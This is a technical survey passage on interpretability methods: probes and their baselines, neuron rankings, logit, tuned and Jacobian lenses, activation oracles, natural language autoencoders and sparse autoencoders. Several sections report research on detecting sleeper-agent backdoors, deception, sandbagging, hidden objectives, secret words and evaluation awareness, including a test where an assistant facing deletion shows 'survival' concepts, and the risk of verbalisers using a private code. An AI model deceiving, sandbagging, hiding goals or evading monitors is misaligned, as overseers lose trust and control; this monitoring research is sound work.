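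There are other ways to fit a probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also uses a support vector machine, which separates the two classes by the widest gap, and a mass-mean probe, whose direction comes from the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. A nonlinear probe has one or more hidden layers between the activation and the prediction, so it can detect information that no single direction captures.

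Poulis and colleagues scored each probe on held-out statements by its AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, a guessing probe scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0.

Comparing layers shows where the information becomes readable. Probes for simple facts were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, whereas probes for equations such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" succeeded only in much later layers. Probes for statements that required counting over five or six cities also succeeded only in late layers. But "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" became readable about as early as the simple facts, which suggests that the model checks two facts instead of counting.

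### What a high score can hide

People usually want to conclude from a high score that the model itself represents the property. This can be wrong for several reasons.

A probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself. Activations often preserve nearly everything about the input, and a powerful enough probe with enough training data can compute almost any property from them. For example, if the activations only identify each word, a probe can memorise that "table" is usually a noun. The probe may also rely on something that correlates with the property. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

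Later layers may never use information that the activations hold. Researchers test whether they do by removing the information and checking whether the output changes. A low probe score doesn't show that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that the probe can't read.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, for the part of speech of each word, with 45 possible tags. They then built a control task by drawing a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and giving the word that tag wherever it occurred. The random tags have no linguistic content, so a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

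$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task, but it was also far better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to keep probes simple, didn't reliably help.

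Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes on that layer use it.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control. The best strategy for the control is pure memorisation, which is a different skill from tagging. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags. This would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether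 success on random labels must come from the probe alone, which is a fair concern because activations do encode word identity.

Control tasks are most useful when they target the shortcut a probe is likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 of the main probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average AUROC of about 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their performance.

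### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it. They imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, sending a label takes $-\log_2 p(y \mid x)$ bits, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and right. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must include the bits needed for him to get one.

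The online code handles this by sending the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any probe. She and Bob each train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until they reach the end. Suppose there are $K$ possible labels and the blocks are $B_1, \dots, B_S$, and let $q_j$ be the probe trained on all the blocks before $B_j$. The total length is

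$$L_{\text{online}} = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

The code is short when the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, because even the early probes predict well. When the probe has to memorise words one by one, the early blocks take many bits to encode.

An alternative, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly:

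$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\Big[\sum_{i} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}\Big] + \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The last term measures how far $\beta$ is from $\alpha$, and it grows as the probe needs more precise or more unusual weights.

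Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo. On the embedding layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the activations encode the random tags better. The online code was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302), which correctly indicates the opposite. On the next layer, the lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits, compared with about 5,100 if all 45 tags were treated as equally likely. The variational method also prunes units that the probe doesn't need. On that same layer, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

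Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Across ten probe designs on the embedding layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The ranking of ELMo's two upper layers by accuracy also changed with the random seed. This supports the advice of Barez and colleagues to repeat any probing experiment over several seeds and data splits.

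### Probes on untrained networks

Another baseline is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. Voita and Titov randomized all of ELMo's weights above the embedding layer, and the part-of-speech probe still reached 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% on the trained model. Random layers pass on the identity of a word and some information about its neighbours, and the probe can learn to predict the part of speech from these.

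Description length separates the two networks more clearly. For parts of speech, the online code took 462 kilobits on the embeddings alone, 294 on the random network and 192 on the trained one. For labelling phrases, such as noun phrases, the figures were 1,149, 1,081 and 570. The random network improved a little on the embeddings for parts of speech and hardly at all for phrases, so most of what the probe found about phrases came from training.

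*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed, with a test stricter than probing, that a flexible enough method can fit an untrained network perfectly. In this test, the researcher proposes an algorithm the model might use and learns a map that locates one of the algorithm's variables in the activations. Swapping that part of the activations between two texts should then change the model's answer in the way the algorithm predicts.

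Sutter and colleagues applied the test to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed variable records the order of the names, which determines whether the answer is "Juana" or "Kristi". With a linear map, the 410-million-parameter model came close to a perfect score only once it was fully trained. With a nonlinear map, even randomly initialised models reached 100%, although they can't do the task at all. Sutter and colleagues also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, including that no layer loses information about the input, for any algorithm and any network that solves the task, some map will align the two.

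The proof guarantees that such a map exists, but not that it works on new data. When the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, the nonlinear map scored poorly. Ordinary held-out sentences, which reused familiar names, had not revealed the problem. So a nonlinear probe needs both test data with new vocabulary and a comparison with an untrained network. Linear probes are safer but may miss some concepts, because some seem to be encoded nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues also admit that they have no formal argument for preferring linear maps.

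### Ranking neurons

A linear probe has one weight per column of the activation table, so its weights can also rank the columns by importance for a concept. Papers on this topic usually call the columns neurons, even when they are coordinates of a layer's output and not units of a feed-forward block. A typical method trains the probe with a penalty on its weights,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{w} \log P_\theta(c_w \mid z_w) + \lambda_1 \|\theta\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|\theta\|_2^2$$

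where $z_w$ is the activation for word $w$ and $c_w$ says whether the word belongs to the concept. Neuron $n$ then gets the score $|\theta_n|$. The $\lambda_1$ term (lasso) pushes most weights to zero and picks out a few neurons, while the $\lambda_2$ term (ridge) spreads weight over groups of correlated ones. Elastic net uses both.

Researchers usually checked a ranking of neurons by training a classifier on only the top ones and reporting its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, pointed out that this confuses the quality of the ranking with that of the classifier. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, mainly in a multilingual version of BERT. In about half of them, one classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than another did with its own best ranking.

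They also proposed Probeless, which trains no classifier and ranks neurons by how much their average activations differ between values of the attribute. Its rankings were usually not the best for classification. But when they shifted the top-ranked neurons towards their averages for another value, such as from masculine to feminine, Probeless usually changed the attribute more often, and with fewer neurons, than the probe-based rankings did. The neurons that help a classifier most are therefore not always the ones the model uses.

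*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) compared six methods for ranking neurons. The table gives the results for parts of speech in BERT. The accuracy columns show results from a plain linear classifier. The last column shows how much a method's top neurons overlap with a ranking pooled from the other methods.

| Method | Basis of the score | Accuracy, top 30 | Accuracy, top 100 | Agreement |
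|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | Probe weights | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.362 |
| Lasso | Probe weights | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.473 |
| Elastic net | Probe weights | not given | not given | 0.514 |
| Probeless | Difference in average activation | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.532 |
| IoU | Overlap between high activation and the concept | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | Greedy choice by a Gaussian classifier | not given | not given | 0.169 |
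| Random | None | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.021 |

Ridge ranks first when the methods are compared by classifier accuracy, but this test favours ridge because ridge is also a linear classifier. The test is also lenient, since 100 random neurons reach 92% accuracy. Probeless ranks first and ridge falls behind when the methods are compared by how well their top neurons agree with those chosen by other methods. Probeless shared up to 66% of its top neurons with elastic net, even though the two methods work quite differently. Its agreement with other methods was also steadier in BERT's last layer, where agreement dropped sharply for lasso and elastic net.

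Methods can agree and still be wrong. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods can outvote a better one, and three of these six are versions of the same penalised probe. This can't fully explain the result, because ridge is one of those three and did badly, while Probeless did best and isn't one of them. None of the methods explicitly searches for concepts in superposition, and a ranking of single neurons is of limited use if the model stores the concept as a direction across many neurons.

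### Do probes work on new datasets?

Held-out examples usually come from the same dataset as the training examples, so they share its quirks. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that could classify statements as true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that such probes lost about 20% of their accuracy on examples as simple as negated statements. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this failure as its reason for prioritizing performance on new kinds of data over performance on familiar data.

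Poulis and colleagues show that the failure depends on the layer. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC of about 0 on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They were systematically wrong, as one would expect if they detected whether the city and country belong together. In the middle layers, such probes handled negation well. An earlier study had concluded that truth takes up two dimensions, one of which flips under negation. Poulis and colleagues found that this holds around layer 12, the layer that study examined, but that the flipping dimension fades in later layers. Someone choosing a layer by accuracy on the training task would have missed these differences, since probes in early and middle layers both scored almost perfectly.

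Transfer between different tasks is harder. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, using seven datasets of general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred among the factual recall datasets but mostly failed elsewhere. Training on six datasets did not make probes transfer reliably to the seventh. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and probes with more similar directions transferred better (a correlation of 0.59). These results are hard to reconcile with one universal direction for correctness, although "orthogonal" is a slight exaggeration, since a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

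Probes trained on a large amount of data still need to be tested on datasets left out of training. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts, a task for which some companies already use probes in live systems. They used 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. With a random split, the probe's AUROC was 0.998. When they held out one whole dataset at a time, AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92 across five probe designs, and accuracy fell from over 99% to between 77% and 81%. A random split puts prompts from every dataset in both the training and test sets, so a probe can improve its score by recognising where a prompt came from.

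Some probes transfer surprisingly well. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and others on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appeared, such as the year 2024. The experimenters derived the probe's direction from generic pairs, such as a question about doing something dangerous followed by "yes" or "no", with no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. The probe still detected triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. The experimenters thought the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would have worked, so this success may not carry over to subtler behaviour.

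Restricting what a probe can read may improve how well it transfers to new datasets. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three held-out datasets. They reduced the training activations to their principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Probes limited to a few well-chosen components did nearly as well on a new dataset as probes trained on it. To choose the components, they had a language model read the texts that scored highest and lowest on each one and judge whether the contrast looked like a general form of deception. Choosing components this way closed 78% of the performance gap on a dataset of insider-trading reports, but only 25% on one about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

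## Can activations be turned into readable words?

A probe can find only a property that someone has named and labelled. Other methods turn an activation into words without labels for a particular property, so they can reveal properties nobody thought to test for. The simplest are lenses, which use the activation to score each token in the model's vocabulary. More recent methods have a language model describe the activation in sentences.

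### Three lenses

The logit lens treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) writes it as

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's final normalisation. It needs no training, and it answers the question of what the model would predict if it stopped at layer $\ell$. This works only if the middle layers store a concept along the same direction as the last layer, which becomes less likely the further a layer is from the output. The readouts are unreliable in early layers and biased towards certain tokens, and on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT, the method fails entirely.

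The tuned lens corrects for the differences between layers by learning a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each one:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training makes the tuned lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final output. The tuned lens therefore measures how well one can predict the final output from layer $\ell$, and it can hide the steps in between. In the Dallas example, an activation that represents Texas is good evidence that the answer will be "Austin", so training favours a map that outputs "Austin" rather than "Texas". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer on prompts with an unstated intermediate step.

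The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in 2026, measures an effect instead of a correlation. Suppose we change the activation at position $t$ in layer $\ell$ slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. For small changes, a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes this shift. The lens averages it over positions and over a thousand prompts:

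$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; t \le t'}{\mathrm{mean}}\; \frac{\partial h_L^{(t')}}{\partial h_\ell^{(t)}}, \qquad \text{Jacobian lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_L^{(t')}$ is the final vector at position $t'$. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. The Jacobian lens shows which words the activation tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts. Averaging is needed because the Jacobian from a single prompt mixes this general tendency with whatever the model is doing with the concept in that prompt. Computing $J_\ell$ takes some work, but each reading then needs only one extra matrix multiplication.

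The Jacobian lens is most informative in the middle layers. Its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they switch to the token the model is about to output. Middle-layer readouts can include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count went on, as well as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

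The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens can be small. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both on Minerva-7B to find prompts where the model suppressed a target word that was present in its activations. Between 61% and 94% of the model's depth, the Jacobian lens found 25 such prompts and the logit lens found 21. Elsewhere the gap was two or three prompts. Finding more prompts doesn't prove that a lens is accurate unless there is an independent way to check which words the model suppressed.

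### Concepts longer than one token

A lens can output only single tokens, so it has no entry for "Golden Gate Bridge". At best it ranks "Golden" and "Bridge" highly, and the person reading the list has to guess that they belong together.

Even a concept with a one-word name usually appears as a scattered list of tokens. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test in which emails reveal that an AI assistant is about to be wiped. The Jacobian lens's top tokens at a colon in a timestamp were "survival", "strategies" and three Chinese words for survival or saving oneself. The theme is clear here, but a study of thousands of prompts needs a rule for which tokens count as expressing the concept.

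The rule for scoring tokens can greatly affect the results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the Jacobian lens to predict whether a specially trained model would output a certain marker. The median AUC over four benchmarks was 0.531 (0.5 is chance) with Anthropic's scoring method, and 0.717 with the same lens but a larger list of words.

Having a language model generate the readout is one way to avoid the single-token limit. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) compares its own lens variants with Oracle Lens, in which a trained model receives an activation and writes phrases of any length.

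### Asking a language model about an activation

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and others introduced in 2024, turns activations into words without any training. The researcher copies an activation from one run into a second prompt designed to get the model to state what the activation encodes. For example, the second prompt might be a repetition pattern, "cat → cat, hello → hello, ? →", with the activation inserted at the question mark. The model's remaining layers then decode the activation, and the answer can be several tokens long. However, the model has not been trained to read activations inserted this way.

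LatentQA, from Pan and others in the same year, adds that training. The researchers give an assistant a system prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, and save activations from the conversation. They then train a second copy of the model to answer questions about those activations, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The correct answers come from the system prompt.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened this training so that the resulting model could answer almost any question. They added yes/no questions from seven classification datasets and a task in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. That made about a million examples, and training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only 10 hours of GPU time. To insert an activation $v_i$, they add it to the oracle's residual stream at a placeholder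 token, after the second layer, scaled to the length of the vector $h_i$ already there:

$$h'_i = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

One test of the oracles used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT, each trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a Llama model that secretly followed instructions encoded in its prompt, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%.

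Oracles' answers depend heavily on the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that simple rewordings raised or lowered their own oracles' scores by about 10%. The oracles also made up answers based on what the questions mentioned. When asked about a request for help with bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up reason to do with memorable brand names. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make oracles less vague and less prone to hallucination by using better conversational data, text sampled from the target model itself, activations from more layers and a new insertion formula. The oracles became much more pleasant to use, but their capabilities improved only marginally.

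### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder, a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation into a text of up to about 500 tokens, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation. If the reconstructed activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the original's information.

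Both models begin as copies of the target model, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to $\ell$, the layer that the activations come from. A learned linear map at its last token produces the reconstruction. With $z$ for the text, $\mathrm{AV}$ for the verbaliser and $\mathrm{AR}$ for the reconstructor, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h_\ell}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h_\ell)}\Big[\big\|h_\ell - \mathrm{AR}(z)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

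Training goes as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes a short list of what a model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Without this warm start, some runs drifted into garbled text even as reconstruction improved.
2. The verbaliser samples several descriptions of each new activation, and the reconstructor converts each one back.
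3. The reconstructor takes an ordinary regression step towards the true activation.
4. The verbaliser can't learn by regression, because gradients don't pass through sampled words. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with the negative of the reconstruction error as its reward. If three descriptions of one activation leave errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes the third more likely and the first less likely. A penalty for moving too far from the warm start helps to keep the text readable.

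Steps 2 to 4 repeat, so each model keeps adapting to the other. The researchers track progress by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h_\ell - \bar h_\ell\|_2^2}$$

which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation $\bar h_\ell$ and 1 if it is perfect. The warm start alone gives about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. Use is expensive too, since each activation requires about 500 tokens of output. Describing every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

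### How accurate are the descriptions?

The loss doesn't measure whether the descriptions are true, and the two models could even develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French before reconstruction. The variance explained fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

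The descriptions also became more informative during training. On five tests where the researchers could tell what an activation should contain, scores rose for all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little (from 83% to 86% on a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6). False claims about the input remained common. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Claims were right more often when they described the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several tokens rather than appearing once. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and use them to form hypotheses, which they check in other ways.

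One such check is to edit the description. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout, changed related words to match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and about half the time it ended the line with "mouse" or "house". At least in this example, the description contained information about something that affects the output.

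Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that a good reconstruction score doesn't show that a description is true. If the verbaliser swapped "true" and "false" in everything it wrote and the reconstructor swapped them back, the score would be the same, but a person would read the opposite of what was meant. Denamganaï also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who gave one autoencoder a warm start on implausible claims. It explained nearly as much variance as a standard one (0.68 against 0.70), but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one. The standard autoencoder's figure had fallen from 21% during reinforcement learning.

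De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. The first two tests used short passages about an unstated theme and factual prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, naming the state whose flag shows the large mammal whose name rhymes with "chair" requires first identifying "bear". A method succeeded if the right word appeared in any of eight outputs or, for a lens, among the top ten tokens. In the third test, a language model read each method's output and picked from ten options the concept behind a steering vector (a direction that pushes a model towards a concept).

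| Method | Unstated theme | Intermediate step | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | 48.0% | 81.5% | 92.8% |
| MAEM | 28.4% | 50.0% | 95.8% |
| Jacobian lens, eight layers | 15.7% | 41.3% | not given |
| Jacobian lens, one layer | 10.8% | 20.7% | 85.3% |
| Patchscopes | 2.9% | 19.6% | not given |
| Search of a 10-million-token corpus | 8.8% | 31.5% | 61.4% |

MAEM, De Schamphelaere and colleagues' own method, is a language model trained to write text whose activations point in the same direction as a given activation. Anyone can check its output by running the text through the original model and measuring how closely the activations match. The autoencoder did best on the first two tests, but its outputs were about four times as long as MAEM's, which gave it more chances to include the right word. When a judge instead decided whether each output named the theme,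 with a correction for chance matches, the autoencoder's lead over MAEM (38.2% against 31.4%) was no longer statistically significant.

WorkspaceBench, which Blank and others released in 2026, tests the same Qwen model on similar problems. In one, the model has to give the chemical symbol for the element with atomic number 26. It answers "Fe", and a method should find the intermediate concept "iron". The benchmark includes only questions that the model answers correctly more than 80% of the time without first reasoning in writing. The concept also must not appear in the prompt or in what the model writes next. According to Denamganaï, natural language autoencoders recovered much of the target content, but nearly every readout also included a claim that the surrounding text contradicted. Lenses became much more competitive when a language model summarised the tokens they produced at many layers.

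### Reading the activation or guessing from the text?

A verbaliser could also produce "iron" by working out the answer itself. The activation holds a good deal of information about the prompt, so the verbaliser could recover the gist of the question about atomic number 26 and answer it from its own knowledge of chemistry. Its description would be correct even if the target model had not represented iron at that point.

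*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that existing benchmarks for verbalisers can be done well without any access to the target model's activations. In its controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected information from the verbaliser rather than from the target model. WorkspaceBench has a similar problem. Its creators chose many of the tasks because they could infer from the prompt what the model should be representing, so a language model given only the prompt is a strong baseline.

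Training can encourage this kind of guessing. Activation Oracles learn to predict the tokens around an activation. Even *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a method designed to reduce hallucination, starts by training a model to reproduce the source text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw their verbalisers quote parts of the input. They point out that a 500-token description can't reproduce a longer text in full, but a summary is enough to guess from.

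A result from De Schamphelaere and colleagues also fits the objection. They gave the Qwen model a neutral sentence with an instruction either to focus on a topic or merely to mention it. MAEM named the topic 23.8% of the time after "focus" and 57.1% after "mention". One would expect the opposite if its output reflected what the model was focusing on, so MAEM may instead be picking up what is prominent in the prompt.

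The best replies come from cases where the text doesn't contain the answer. Karvonen and colleagues recovered secret words that were in the weights of the fine-tuned models but not in the prompts. The oracle had been trained only on the original model, so it must have got the words from the activations. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested MAEM without any text. They trained small backdoors into the Qwen model. When a trigger word appears, each backdoor adds a fixed direction to the residual stream and makes the model output a short list of words. Given only that direction, MAEM wrote at least one of the words in 85% of its samples, compared with at most 2% when the samples were scored against another backdoor's list.

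The clearest evidence that natural language autoencoders describe activations rather than guess is a steering experiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a direction for "this is a test" to the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 on six evaluations. The descriptions then mentioned testing more often, and subtracting the direction made them mention it less, even on benchmarks where the model's answers never brought it up. The prompts were the same, so the changes in the descriptions came from the activations. Autoencoders have also helped in audits of a model with a hidden objective, but this is weaker evidence against guessing because the verbaliser started as a copy of that model, and its own weights could have contained that objective.

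These experiments show that verbalisers can read activations, but not how much of an ordinary description comes from doing so. Denamganaï measured how useful the descriptions are to someone who has to tell true claims from false ones. For 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model wrote true accounts of each conversation and false versions that changed one or two claims. A judge then tried to pick the true account using only the autoencoder's description. Some accounts are easy to pick without evidence, so Denamganaï also ran the judge with a description from the wrong conversation and reported the gain over that floor:

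$$\text{gain} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}{1 - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The gain was 12%, and about 25% for a second model, Gemma-3-12B. A judge that read the conversation itself gained between 92% and 100%. With an Activation Oracle's answer in place of the description, the gain was 19%, though the oracle was asked only one general question, which is not how its developers meant it to be used. With the logit lens, the gain was at most 7%. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation they came from (an AUC of 0.857), so they carried the gist but few of the details.

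People can check claims about a conversation by reading it, without using activations, so Denamganaï also tested something that the text doesn't settle. The two models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. Running each question again without the hint showed whether the hint had changed the answer or pointed to the one the model would have given anyway. A linear probe on the activation just before the answer could partly tell these cases apart, with an AUC of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma on one set of questions. Yet none of the autoencoders' descriptions at that position, 465 for Qwen and 630 for Gemma, mentioned the hint. The absence of something from a description is therefore poor evidence that the activation doesn't contain it.

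## How are activations broken down into features, and how are the features labelled?

Lenses and verbalisers describe one activation at a time. Dictionary learning instead learns a fixed set of units to describe every activation in a layer. After labelling the units once, a researcher can count how often each is active across millions of texts. Most papers call these units features, and some call them concepts or latents.

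Poché and colleagues break the work into four steps:

1. Run a dataset through the model up to a chosen layer and save the activation at every token.
2. Learn a dictionary, which means training a small second model to turn each activation into a list of feature strengths, and the list back into an activation.
3. Label each feature, usually by looking at the texts where it is strongest.
4. Measure how much each feature matters to the output, for example by multiplying its strength by the gradient of the output with respect to that strength.

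The goal is demanding, because someone who can predict the feature strengths from the text, and the output from the feature strengths, can simulate the model. The gradient in step 4 only estimates the effect of switching a feature off. If a Texas feature has strength 2, and the logit for "Austin" rises by 1.5 per unit of strength, the feature's importance is 2 × 1.5 = 3. Switching the feature off may lower the logit by more or less than 3, because the rest of the model isn't linear.

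### Sparse autoencoders

The most common dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write its first half, the encoder, in the form below. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation $h$ from the strengths $f$:

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

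Here $g$ is traditionally a ReLU, and $d_i$ is the direction the autoencoder has learned for feature $i$. There are usually many more features than dimensions (eight times as many in the autoencoders that Arora and colleagues used). Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|_2$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so most of them stay at zero on any given token. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise lower it by halving every strength and doubling the length of every $d_i$, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

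Suppose a layer has three dimensions and the dictionary has four features:

| Feature | Direction | Dot product with $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2 |
| City | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Legal language | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 |
| Question | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.16 |

At the token "Dallas", the activation is $h = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0)$, which is twice the Texas direction plus the city direction. For simplicity, the encoder here uses the same directions as the decoder. The encoder's dot products give the right strengths for Texas and city, but the question feature also gets 0.16 because its direction overlaps with the others. A bias of −0.2 on every feature removes this false reading. It also lowers the other two strengths to 1.8 and 0.8, so the rebuilt activation, (1.08, 1.44, 0.8), is too short. The penalty in the loss similarly shrinks the strengths.

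A top-k autoencoder avoids this by keeping the $k$ largest strengths and setting the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, so its loss is only the reconstruction error. With $k = 2$, the example keeps Texas at 2 and city at 1 and rebuilds the activation perfectly. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of features, whether it is a comma or the last word of a complicated argument.

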